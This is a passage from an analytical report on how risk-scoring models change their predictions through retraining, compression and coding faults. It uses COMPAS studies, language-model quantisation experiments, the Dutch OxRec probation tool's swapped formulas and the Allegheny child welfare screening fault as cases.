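With model A as the baseline and model B as the only competitor, both measures are 40%. A third model, C, agrees with A except that it puts person 3 in the high category and person 1 in the low one. It is also wrong about three people. Adding C leaves discrepancy at 40%, because switching from A to either competitor changes at most four predictions. Ambiguity rises to 60%, because six people's categories now depend on which model the institution picks.

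Marx and colleagues measured discrepancy and ambiguity on real records, including those of 5,380 American defendants whom courts had scored with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. They fitted their own simple models to predict rearrest and did not test COMPAS itself. Their models add up points for 18 yes-or-no facts, such as being 25 or younger or having two or more prior offences. The best model was wrong about 32.7% of the people it was fitted to. Using an exact search for competing models that were at most one percentage point less accurate, they found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. On people held back from the fitting, the most discrepant model changed 15.1% of the best model's predictions, and its error rate was 34.5%, compared with 33.4% for the best model. Across eight data sets on rearrest and failure to appear, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

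The 17% is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the competing model that disagreed most. When they fitted 1,100 models with a standard statistical package, varying only its settings, they found a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. An ordinary update is probably closer to this second experiment. But an analyst who finds little disagreement among a handful of alternatives can't rule out that models they didn't try may disagree more.

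Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. When there are only two possible predictions, two models disagree about a person only if exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. That limit is about 66% for the COMPAS records, compared with 11% for a model that is wrong 5% of the time and a competitor within one percentage point of it. Reoffending is hard to predict, so equally accurate models can disagree about it much more often.

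The choice of model affects some groups more than others. For violent rearrest, the predictions for 72.9% of African Americans depended on which model was used, compared with 37.2% of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the measures from yes-or-no predictions to scores by counting people whose score could change by more than a chosen amount. Its analysis of rearrest found an ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. The two studies define a conflict differently, so their percentages aren't comparable, and the most affected group isn't the same in both. The later paper also found that ambiguity and discrepancy vary considerably with the performance measure used to decide which models are equally good, such as the AUC or calibration error.

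An institution that adds a second criterion may still have many models to choose from. When Marx and colleagues looked for the models with the smallest gap in accuracy between African Americans and everyone else, they found 102 that were within one per cent of the best on that criterion too.

### Churn between successive versions

Engineers encountered the same problem when updating software. In 2016, Milani Fard and colleagues studied it as "churn", the disagreement between a model and its replacement. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) also applies the term to differences between two trainings of the same neural network, with the same data and design. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) lists the random starting values, the order of the training data, the preprocessing and the hardware as sources of randomness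 in training.

The 2018 paper measured churn on a public set of advertising data by training the same network twice and taking the average absolute difference between the two sets of scores. It then tested a method in which two copies train side by side and each learns partly from the other's predictions. This reduced the difference by 35%, about as much as averaging two separate networks did, but the finished system needed only one network. The average difference is a useful measure for risk scores because the number of random flips at a cut-off is roughly proportional to it. A 35% reduction should therefore prevent about a third of the flips, if scores near the cut-off become steadier by the same proportion.

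Much of the later work is aimed at preventing only harmful churn. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) focuses on negative flips, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong. It treats a flip from one wrong answer to another as benign, which is reasonable for sorting photographs but less reasonable for assigning risk categories. If a prisoner belongs in the low category and an update moves him from medium to high, both labels are wrong, but the change may lose him a place in a programme. Counting negative flips also requires known outcomes, which aren't needed to count all flips.

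*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) connected churn to predictive multiplicity. The next version of a model is likely to be one of the many that perform about as well as the current one, so an institution can examine how much those models disagree to estimate, before an update, which predictions are likely to change.

### Answer flips after compression

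Suppliers often compress large models to make them cheaper to run, commonly through quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied six kinds of quantisation to language models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and tested them on seven sets of questions. Accuracy moved by no more than 2%, yet all but one of the methods caused many answers to flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right, up to 13.6% of answers. On multiple-choice questions, also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the number of flips by 20% to 40%.

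Compression corrects about as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap between the probabilities a model gives to its first and second choices. Margins are smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. In one 4-bit version of the largest Llama 2 model, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. If the original model had answered 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, about 30 right answers would be lost and 53 wrong ones would change, of which perhaps a third, or 18, would become right. Accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, although 83 answers would have changed.

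Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones behave similarly. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 altered copies of 19 models, including some from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. She covered nine kinds of alteration, from rounding to removing whole layers. At each step of a text, she compared the original model's top-ranked word with the copy's.

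The share of choices that changed, or flips, was close to the average total variation between the two models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. With two options, if one model gives the first option 60% and the other gives it 55%, the total variation is 5 points. The ratio of flips to total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. Compression reports usually give the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which is a poorer guide to flips. Felicio found that the number of flips it implied varied fourfold between models and texts. When she compared pairs of compressed models tested on different material, the model with more flips had the lower divergence in 11% of cases, but the lower total variation in only 1%.

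*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) comes closer to risk scoring. It tests Laya, a fairly small model that reads a text and a question about it, then gives each listed answer a probability. It compares each compressed version with the original on 1,221 items of a kind Laya had seen in training and on 800 public test questions unlike its training data.

| Alteration | Flips on familiar items | Flips on unfamiliar items |
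|---|---|---|
| Storing numbers at half precision | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Deleting six layers | 0.9% | 9.1% |

A supplier that checked only familiar items would have greatly underestimated the changes. The contrast is probably larger than most institutions would see, because Laya did little better than guessing on the public questions and so had small margins there. The familiar items were also synthetic, with answers written by other language models.

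Technical choices that a buyer would never see greatly affected the model's decisions. A standard 8-bit compression routine changed 30% of Laya's decisions, nearly all because of one component. When Khan and Tiwari left that component uncompressed, the figure fell to 2.9%. They also found at least nine 8-bit copies of Laya on a public model-sharing website, but no accompanying evaluation of changed decisions.

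Deleting six layers hardly changed Laya's first choices on familiar items but badly distorted its probabilities. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. An institution that only needs the most likely option might not notice, but the distortion could matter a great deal to one with a cut-off at 20%. Suppose an alteration squares the odds behind every score. A score of 50% (even odds) stays the same, so nobody crosses 50%. But a score of 33% (odds of 1 to 2) becomes 20% (odds of 1 to 4), so everyone who used to score between 20% and 33% drops out of the high category. A flip count is therefore informative only if researchers count flips at the cut-off the institution uses.

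Khan and Tiwari corrected most of the distortion by rescaling all the probabilities with a single number, which reduced the gap to 3.6%. They also tested Felicio's rule about total variation, which held fairly well for rounding on familiar items but not for deleted layers. On unfamiliar items, there were typically 1.75 flips per unit rather than about one. An institution that can run both versions would do better to count the flips directly.

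### One case across a hundred models

An institution may also want to know which of its cases would flip. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combine two measures to find them. Both use an ensemble, which is a group of separately trained models whose scores the researchers average. The ensemble margin is the distance of the average score from 50%, the cut-off in their experiments. Local prediction variability is the average amount by which the individual models' scores move when the researchers add a little random noise to the input. The noise goes into the numbers that represent the text inside the model, so no words change. The consistency of a case is

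c = |f̄ − ½| − v,

where f̄ is the average score and v is the variability.

Suppose two cases both have an average score of 62%, a margin of 0.12 from a 50% cut-off. If noise moves the scores by 2 points in the first case and 15 points in the second, their consistencies are 0.10 and −0.03. The average score alone does not show that the second case is much less stable. An institution with a cut-off of 20% would measure the margin from 20% instead.

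Banerjee and colleagues used four public data sets. In two, versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa judged whether a film review was positive or whether two sentences meant the same thing. In the other two, the language model T0 read personal records and predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 a year or would open a savings deposit. For each combination of data and model, the researchers trained many copies that differed only in their random seeds and kept 100 whose error rates were within three points of the best. They then drew groups of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 30 models, 500 times for each size, and compared the results with those of all 100.

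The researchers tested the measure as a way to choose cases for human review. They sent cases with low consistency to a reviewer, who they assumed was always right, and let the system decide the rest. On 408 pairs of sentences, the full ensemble of 100 BERT models was wrong about 17% of the time before any review. With a single model, about 40% of its errors escaped review. The share fell to about 25% with three models and about 15% with all 100, and most of the improvement came from the first ten.

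The researchers set the threshold so that the share of cases sent to the reviewer could exceed the ensemble's error rate by up to 15 percentage points, which allows nearly a third of all the sentence pairs to be reviewed. The ensemble also sent more correct predictions to the reviewer than a single model did, so part of its benefit comes from extra work for staff.

For individual cases, the combined measure matched the disagreement among the 100 models better than either the margin or the variability did alone. The pairs of sentences on which the models almost never disagreed had a consistency above 0.4, which requires an average score above 90% or below 10%. An institution could therefore use a few models to identify people whose category would probably stay the same after retraining. But models that agree can still be wrong, for example because they learned from the same biased records.

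The paper also proves that a case with high consistency across all the good models will probably have high consistency in a small ensemble. The proof applies only to cases on which every model's score is already within some distance ε₂ of the average. Even then, one term in the bound on the chance of failure is

2 exp(−Mε₁²/(8ε₂²)),

where M is the number of models and ε₁ is the tolerated loss of consistency. With ten models, a tolerance of 0.01 and scores within 0.05 of the average, the term comes to 1.9. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case, and bringing the term down to 5% would take about 740 models. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative. The practical argument for using ten models rests on their experiments.

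### Language models as risk raters

A language model can rate risk if someone describes a case in words and asks for a category. A hospital might ask for a triage level, or a bank might ask whether a payment looks fraudulent. The T0 experiments used this method, with software turning each row of a table into text. The answer can change when the same request is repeated, when the request is reworded or when the model version changes, and an experiment has to distinguish these causes.

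Repeated runs can differ because many systems choose each word partly at random, in proportion to its probability. If a model labels a patient "urgent" in 90% of runs, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the model hasn't changed. If an update then lowers the 90% to 80%, a run of the old version and a run of the new one will disagree 26% of the time. Two runs of the new version will disagree 32% of the time, so the average disagreement within a version is 25%, only one point less than the disagreement between versions. In general, the update adds (p − q)² to that average, where p and q are the two probabilities. An experimenter who runs each version once can therefore easily miss a change that sends one such patient in ten to a different queue. Running each version many times and comparing how often each labels the patient "urgent" shows the change much more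 clearly.

A developer can remove the randomness by making the system always choose the most probable answer, but its answers can still be sensitive to other changes. Khan and Tiwari reran the original Laya on 2,294 items in different orders and batches, and no decisions changed. When they rounded the model's numbers to 4 bits, it changed a fifth of its decisions on unfamiliar questions. So a supplier's report that its rater gives the same answer every time doesn't help buyers predict what the next version will do.

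The way a request is written can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same. Khan and Tiwari cite a study by Stekel of models that, like Laya, read all the options together. Putting the options in a different order changed 12% to 23% of their answers. A hospital that lists its triage levels from most to least urgent might therefore get different ratings from one that lists them in reverse. Khan and Tiwari also cite Azizi and colleagues, who deleted the definitions of all the options from the requests to a similar model and found that its accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the model relied largely on the labels. If a hospital tightened its written definition of "urgent" but kept the label, such a model's ratings might hardly change.

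The models in these experiments answered exam questions, classified public records or handled synthetic items. None of the experiments used real triage notes, court files or fraud reports, so their flip rates are not estimates for hospitals, courts or banks. A hospital could estimate its own flip rate by running a few hundred old triage notes several times through each model version with each prompt wording.

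### Whether flips affect only borderline cases

Much of the evidence suggests that flips happen only to people who were already close to the cut-off, which some might take to mean that little is lost. Dutta and colleagues found that answers with small margins were the most likely to change. Khan and Tiwari used the original margins to predict which of Laya's decisions would flip under 4-bit rounding, and did so quite well, with an AUC of 0.91.

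There is also good reason to think that such flips do little harm on average. A cut-off of 20% implies that a missed case does four times as much harm as a needless treatment, or 4 units against 1. For a person with a true risk of 21%, the expected harm is 0.79 units with treatment and 0.84 without it, so a flip that denies this person treatment adds 0.05 units. For someone with a true risk of 40%, the same flip adds a full unit, which is 20 times as much.

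However, this reasoning holds only if a person's true risk is near the cut-off, and an institution sees only the score. A person who scores 21% under one model might score 40% under another that is just as accurate. At most one of those scores can be the true risk, and the models' overall accuracy does not show which is closer. Marx and colleagues found that 44% of defendants in the COMPAS records could get a different prediction from a model that was almost as accurate, which is too many to dismiss as a few borderline cases.

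Distance from the cut-off also misses some of the cases that flip. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) compared two ways of predicting which results would change when researchers retrained a model on a fresh sample of its data. The first used the uncertainty of a single model's prediction, which in a yes-or-no task is greatest at 50%. The second was to train one extra model and see where the two disagreed. The second method worked better on all eight chemistry data sets, which suggests that an extra model can identify flips that closeness to the cut-off misses. Banerjee and colleagues similarly found that the margin works better when combined with local variability.

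The objection is weakest for software faults. Retraining and rounding mostly move scores slightly up or down. Felicio found that compression reduced the margins of fragile choices about as often as it increased them. But a coding error that drops one field from the file can take 20 points off the score of every person with an entry in that field and leave all other scores unchanged. Many of the people it moves across a cut-off would otherwise have scored far from it.

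## Deployed tools whose scores were wrong or were changed

Unlike a fault introduced in an experiment, a fault in a deployed tool can be accidental, and someone has to find it before anyone can measure its effect. The best-documented example is OxRec, which Dutch probation officers used from 2018 until 12 February 2026 to predict reoffending. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026), a report by the Dutch justice and security inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), concluded that the probation service had never applied the tool correctly. Because OxRec's developers had published its formulas, anyone can also calculate how a fault changed one person's score.

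### From thirteen answers to a category

Researchers at Oxford built OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch version uses 13 facts about a suspect or offender, including age, sex, past violence, income and drug use. The software adds up the weights assigned to each answer and converts the sum into a chance of reoffending within one year and within two, both for offences of any kind ("general" reoffending) and for violent ones. For general reoffending, a two-year score below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium, and above 50% is high. The cut-offs for violent reoffending are 10% and 30%.

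Officers must complete OxRec whenever they advise a prosecutor or court about someone, and the software copies the percentage and the category into their report. They used the tool about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, adapted the Swedish model to the Netherlands using the records of 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation. They fitted separate formulas because the two groups reoffended at different rates: 44% of the prisoners committed some new offence within two years, compared with 28% of the others. If *s* is the sum of a person's weights, the two-year chance of general reoffending is

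detained: 1 − 0.4450^exp(0.8604 × (s − 0.0392))

not detained: 1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × (s − 0.0392)).

The 0.0392 compensates for an input that the Dutch version leaves out. When *s* equals 0.0392, the exponent is 1, and the formulas give 55.5% for someone who has been detained and 43.9% for someone who has not. The same answers therefore produce scores nearly 12 percentage points apart, depending on which formula the software uses.

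### Three coding faults

The inspectorate found that the programmers had swapped the two formulas, so people who had not been detained got scores that were too high, and people who had been detained got scores that were too low. The published formulas give the following two-year scores for general reoffending. The last column omits the weight for length of detention, which appears only in the formula for detained people.

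| Correct score | Score shown if the person was not detained | Score shown if the person was detained for six months or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.5% | 16.6% |
| 30% | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| 40% | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 62.9% | 39.5% |

Someone who had not been detained moved from medium to high risk if their correct score was between about 39.5% and 50%. Fazel and colleagues had noted that very few people on probation had a predicted risk above the upper cut-off. With the right formula, almost no one in this group would have been rated high risk.

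The second fault was that the software treated people detained for less than six months as if they had never been detained. On its own, this would have given them the wrong formula, but because the formulas were swapped, they got the right one. Of the released prisoners in the validation sample, 76% had been detained for less than six months, so the two faults would have cancelled out for most of them.

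Swapping the formulas back without changing the six-month rule would create a new error, because people with short detentions would start to get the formula for people who were never detained. A correct score of 50% would then become 39.5%. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid reported in its letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), that the probation service corrected the swap in autumn 2025. The letter mentions "some" adjustments to the software but does not describe any change to the six-month rule. The service kept using OxRec for several months after the correction.

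The third fault was a wrong number. In the general reoffending score, drug use should add 0.571 to the sum, and the software added 0.512. The difference of 0.059 affects only drug users. For a detained drug user whose correct score is 50%, the chance of not reoffending is 0.5, and the wrong weight raises this to

0.5^exp(−0.8604 × 0.059) = 0.5^0.9505 ≈ 0.517.

The score therefore falls from 50% to 48.3%, or to 48.4% with the other formula. A detained drug user needs a correct score of about 51.8% to reach the high category.

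A shift of less than two points can still affect many people. About 24% of the validation sample used drugs. At that rate, roughly 10,500 of the 43,500 assessments a year would be of people who used drugs. If 2% of those people scored in each percentage point just above 50%, the wrong weight alone would move about 380 of them a year from high to medium.

The faults also interacted. For example, suppose a drug user who has not been detained should score 40%. The swap alone would raise his score to 50.6%, which is in the high category. The wrong drug weight lowers it to 48.9%, which is nearly nine points too high but in the correct category. Correcting only the drug weight would therefore have moved him into the wrong category.

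### How far the scores moved

To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate created a data set with every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million. It calculated each score twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did. The second calculation included the coding faults and omitted two inputs from the original Swedish model, migration background and severe mental disorder.

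For general reoffending, the software's score was too low in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2. Some errors exceeded 15 points. The errors for violence were smaller. The score was too low in 58% of combinations, by an average of 1 point, and too high in the rest, by an average of 0.8. The largest errors were around 5 points. The two violence formulas are more similar, so swapping them changes the score less. For example, someone who had not been detained and whose correct violence score was 10% would get 11.3%.

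| Category produced by the software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These figures agree with the earlier formula for the number of flips. The general score was off by an average of about 5.2 points in either direction. With two cut-offs, errors of that size would flip 21% if about 2% of the combinations lay in each percentage point near a cut-off. OxRec's errors could therefore put a fifth of the combinations in the wrong category without an unusual concentration of borderline cases.

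On average, the general score was only about 2 points too low and the violence score about a quarter of a point too low, because scores that were too high partly offset scores that were too low.

### What the 21% counts

The 21% is a share of combinations, and the inspectorate's appendix describes no weighting by how common each one is. A common combination, such as a 30-year-old man with a short detention, counts the same as one that no probation officer has ever seen. Multiplying 21% by 43,500 therefore doesn't show that OxRec put about 9,000 people a year in the wrong category.

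Each yes-or-no input is split evenly across the simulated combinations, so women make up half of the cases, although they were 6% of the released prisoners and 12% of the people on probation in the validation sample. Half of the cases have a severe mental disorder, compared with 3% of the Swedish prisoners. The true share of people in the wrong category could be higher or lower than 21%, depending on how many real people scored near the cut-offs.

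The lack of weighting could also have reversed the apparent direction of the error. Three of the four bands for length of detention are six months or longer, so people with long detentions, whose scores the swap lowered, probably make up much of the simulation. They were much rarer in the validation sample. If the software had scored that sample, the swap would have raised the scores of the 6,329 people on probation and lowered those of 1,962 released prisoners. The other errors are mostly too small to change this. Officers may have assessed a different mix of people after 2018, but the finding that OxRec mostly underestimated risk may well not hold for them.

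The result also depends on what the software is compared with. The inspectorate compared it with a version that used migration background and severe mental disorder, but the Dutch formulas that Fazel and colleagues published leave both out. Under those formulas, omitting the two factors is correct and only the coding faults count as errors. The inspectorate did not report a separate figure for the coding faults, although the ministry's letter attributes the whole 21% to them.

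The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid gave a third figure in its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), where it stated that the tool had misjudged the risk in about a quarter of the recommendations. It did not explain how it calculated this. If the figure counts cases in which the general category, the violent category or both were wrong, the share must lie between 21%, if every violent error coincided with a general one, and 27%, if none did. A quarter fits that range, but this reading is a guess. In any case, the simulation contained only combinations of inputs, not recommendations.

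If the probation service has kept the answers that officers entered, it could get a better count by recalculating every past score with the correct formulas and checking how many people change category. At 43,500 uses a year, that would be about 300,000 assessments over seven years. The inspectorate states that it did not investigate which actual cases had the wrong category.

### More than seven years unnoticed

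The inspectorate found all three faults during an investigation that ran from January to October 2025, though it had not set out to look for a swapped formula. It used the program code, design documents and record of past software versions to establish that the faults dated from the tool's introduction in 2018. The inspectorate had begun to supervise algorithms in the justice system in 2025, partly because of earlier scandals over childcare benefits and student grants, and it chose probation because officers had to use the tools and the results reached the courts.

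OxRec had already drawn public criticism in 2020, when the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that its neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. A national newspaper covered the story, members of parliament asked questions, and the minister and the probation service defended the tool. The debate was about which inputs OxRec should use, and it did not reveal that the software was applying the wrong formula to them.

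As part of its defence, the service said the neighbourhood score changed a person's probability by only 0 to 2 points on average. But a one-point shift would change the category of about 4% of people, or some 1,700 a year, given two cut-offs and 2% of people in each one-point band near them.

The validation study could not have revealed the coding faults, because Fazel and colleagues tested their formulas on research data and did not test the software that officers would use. Their AUCs for the Dutch data were between 0.65 and 0.69. Measuring the AUC of the live scores might not have revealed the faults either, because the swap did not change the order of scores among people who had not been detained.

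A calibration check within that group would probably have found the swap. Someone on probation whose correct score was 28%, the group's actual reoffending rate in the validation sample, got a score of about 35%. By the earlier sample-size formula, an analyst needs a little over 300 outcomes to detect a 7-point gap. The service could have had that many by 2021, even with a two-year wait for outcomes. The analyst would still have had to rule out other explanations, such as a change in policing since 2012, but the gap would have justified checking the code. The much smaller error from the drug weight would have been far harder to detect. The inspectorate found that the service carried out no periodic validation and had too few software tests to catch the faults.

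The inspectorate told the probation service's boards about the faults in July 2025, but the service did not pause the tool until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times in between, with the swap corrected for part of that period. In December 2025, the tool's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, still listed it as in use.

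In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked why the service had not stopped using OxRec sooner. State Secretary Van Bruggen replied that so many officers relied on it that the service needed time to prepare new working arrangements. Officers now assess the risk without OxRec, for example by having a colleague check their judgement. The ministry wants the service to resume using OxRec after a full check of the software, and promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

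### From a wrong category to wrong advice

Nobody has measured how many people received different advice or a different sentence because of the faults, and the inspectorate did not try to. According to Van Bruggen, nobody can measure this in retrospect, because the advice always rested on an officer's judgement, which cannot be reconstructed.

A study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on officers' final judgements, though the score was not decisive. For violent reoffending, the score was the strongest factor. In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgements agreed with OxRec's category in 78% of cases. This does not show that OxRec caused the agreement, since an officer and a tool that consider the same criminal record will often reach the same conclusion independently.

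The combined figures do not show that officers adopted 78% of the faulty categories, because officers may have disagreed with OxRec more often when its category was wrong, or adjusted their own view to match it. The inspectorate's interviews with only five officers do not resolve this. The officers gave the tool and their own estimate equal weight and said that OxRec sometimes decided a doubtful case, though some added that they could certainly depart from it.

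A training podcast for staff suggests how a small error could have affected advice. The trainer discusses a case in which OxRec rates the risk as low but the officer thinks it is medium. He or she suggests checking whether the score is one or two points short of medium, and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. That is sensible if the score is accurate to within a point or two. But a person who had been detained for a year and whose correct score was 35% would have got about 28%. An officer following the suggestion would have treated that score as just short of medium, without knowing it was seven points too low.

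The inspectorate also found 97 published court judgments that refer to an OxRec estimate. All of them concern general reoffending, where the errors were larger. Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, so the real number is probably higher.

### Changes made on purpose

The largest change to OxRec's scores was a deliberate recalibration for the Netherlands. Fazel and colleagues made it because reoffending was less common there and the Swedish model predicted far too many offences. They kept the Swedish weights and changed the numbers that convert the weighted sum into a percentage. A general score of 50% under the Swedish formula becomes 37.5% under the Dutch formula for detained people and 29.8% under the other Dutch formula.

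These reductions of 12 and 20 points are bigger than most of the errors that the coding faults caused, but they were well founded. The developers checked them against the recorded outcomes of 15,401 people and published the new formulas. The size of a shift therefore does not show whether it is a fault. An auditor who compared the new scores with the Swedish ones without knowing about the recalibration would have reported a serious problem that did not exist.

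The inspectorate still considered the recalibration insufficient and wanted the service to retrain the model on Dutch data, so that the weights would also reflect Dutch offenders. Fazel and colleagues had judged new weights unnecessary because predicted and observed totals agreed after recalibration. This agreement shows the scores were about right on average, but it is weaker evidence that a particular person's score was right.

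The probation service also deliberately dropped migration background, which the original model used, because scoring people by ethnicity would conflict with the Dutch constitution. Instead of refitting the other weights, the developers gave everyone the same value for migration background, 30.75%, which is the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. In the Swedish data, a migration background slightly lowered the predicted risk. Its weight for general reoffending is −0.1275, and 30.75% of that is the −0.0392 in the formulas.

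The compromise raises migrants' scores and lowers everyone else's, compared with a version that uses migrant status as an input. Under the Dutch formula, a detained migrant who would have scored 50% gets 52.7%, and a detained non-migrant who would have scored 50% gets 48.8%. The change was meant to prevent unequal treatment, but it moved migrants near the cut-off into the high category. Whether this counts as an error is partly a legal question, since the alternative is to give people with otherwise identical answers different scores because of their origin.

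Severe mental disorder was dropped as an input because the Dutch records did not contain it, so the formula assumes that nobody has one. That works reasonably well for a whole population, in which such disorders are rare, but it makes the score too low for a person with psychosis. The software gives the officer no way to enter the condition. The notes of Fazel and colleagues list this input as missing only from the violence formulas, so the omission probably did not affect the general score.

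The inputs are also defined differently from those in the original Swedish model, in 11 of 13 cases according to the inspectorate. In the original, a person had a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children. The simulation compared formulas and took the answers as given, so the 21% does not include any errors caused by these differences.

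### Correct arithmetic in the same software

The probation service uses three other tools, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectorate also checked their code and found no faults. These tools are much simpler than OxRec. Each answer is worth a whole number of points, and the total determines the category. On STATIC-99R, for example, up to 1 point is low, 2 or 3 is low to moderate, 4 or 5 is moderate to high, and 6 or more is high. Officers can see the points for every answer, but they cannot see OxRec's weights.

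When officers use several of the tools, the manuals require a combined category, which the software leaves them to work out. A high result on STABLE-2007 raises the STATIC-99R category by one level, and a low result lowers it by one. If a man has 3 points on STATIC-99R and a high result on STABLE-2007, his combined category is moderate to high, but an officer who forgets the adjustment will leave him at low to moderate. The inspectorate identified this risk but didn't measure how often the error happens.

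The categories may also be inaccurate even when the arithmetic is correct. The only Dutch validation of STATIC-99R used data from 1995 to 2002 and did not examine calibration, and the other two tools have no Dutch validation. According to the developer's figures, the low-to-moderate category covers risks from 7.8% to 9.7%, a range of less than 2 percentage points. If the risk for Dutch offenders differs by 2 points from that of the mostly North American men in the original data, the label could be wrong for everyone in the category.

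Officers could also misread a correct label. "High" means a risk of at least 19.6% on STATIC-99R, but more than 50% for general reoffending on OxRec. The software gives no percentage for sexual offence tools such as STATIC-99R, so an officer who uses both tools may not notice the difference.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the accidental and deliberate changes. The scores are for general reoffending within two years.

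| What happened | Deliberate? | Effect on one person | Categories changed | How long it lasted | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxRec: swapped formulas | No | 30% becomes 38% without detention; 50% becomes 40% after a long one | Included in the 21% | 2018 to autumn 2025 | Inspectors read the code |
| OxRec: wrong drug weight | No | 50% becomes 48% for a drug user | Included in the 21% | From 2018; no repair date published | Inspectors read the code |
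| OxRec: recalibration for the Netherlands | Yes | 50% becomes 38% or 30% | Not reported | 2018 until the pause | The developers published it |
| OxRec: migration background left out | Yes | 50% becomes 53% for a migrant and 49% for others | Included in the 21% | 2018 until the pause | The developers published it |
| Sexual offence tools: combined category not calculated | Not stated | One level too high or too low if the officer makes a mistake | Not measured | Not stated | Inspectors compared the software with the manuals |

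This table can include only discovered faults. OxRec's faults were relatively easy to confirm once inspectors looked, because the formulas were public, the probation service had kept its old code, and a government inspectorate could demand to see it. Outsiders may not have access to the formula or code of a commercial product.

The known cases therefore can't show how common such faults are, or how large a typical one is. Large errors are easier to notice than small ones, so the known cases probably exaggerate the typical size. They may also exaggerate how long faults last, because a programmer who corrects a mistake after a week has little reason to publish a report about it. But some faults may last until an institution retires the tool, and never be found.

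An inspection is more informative when it reports its negative results, because readers can then see how many tools the inspectors checked. In this inspection, they found coding faults in one of four tools. They had chosen the tools that seemed most likely to do harm, so the four were not a random sample of risk tools. Even if they had been, the usual 95% interval for the share with such faults would run from under 1% to about 81%.

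## Whether staff and organisations notice wrong scores

Staff may not notice that a risk score is wrong even when they make the final decision, which is the safeguard institutions often cite in response to worries about errors. For example, Dutch probation officers were free to depart from OxRec, yet its coding faults went unnoticed for more than seven years. Field evidence shows that staff sometimes make sound decisions despite wrong scores, but there is hardly any evidence of staff tracing those scores back to a fault.

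### A fault at a child welfare hotline

When someone calls the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means having a social worker investigate the family. In August 2016, the county gave its call workers a risk tool, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes. For each child in a report, one model estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home, and another estimates the chance of another call about the child. The software converts each estimate into a whole number from 1 to 20 and shows the call worker the highest number for any child on either model. If one child scores 15 for a new call and 17 for removal, and no other child scores higher, the worker sees 17.

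A removal score of 18 or more for any child also flags the report as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker can still close the report if a supervisor approves.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some of the model's inputs. A family with a long history in the county's records could therefore be scored with part of that history missing. The county disclosed the fault and let the researchers study it. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such faults are not uncommon, but that it is uncommon for an agency to be this open about them.

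The researchers recalculated the scores from the county's records to get reference scores, then compared these with the scores on the workers' screens. They left out reports without a score, reports the county must investigate by law, and reports about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals, each of which may concern several children.

The reference is imperfect because records change after a call. For example, the county may later list a different adult as the suspected abuser, and the recalculated score will then differ from the original even if the software worked properly.

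Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later paper with the same main title, reanalysed the case using 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017. Their counts show how often the flag was wrong:

| | Flag shown | No flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score calls for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Reference score does not | 41 | 8,056 |

The displayed score matched the reference exactly in only 22% of referrals, was too low in 53% and was too high in 24%. Most errors were small, with about 10% of cases off by more than 5 points. But the flag depends on a cut-off, and it was missing from 69% of the referrals that should have had it. The rule meant to bring in a second person used the same inputs as the score, so the fault also disabled much of the human review.

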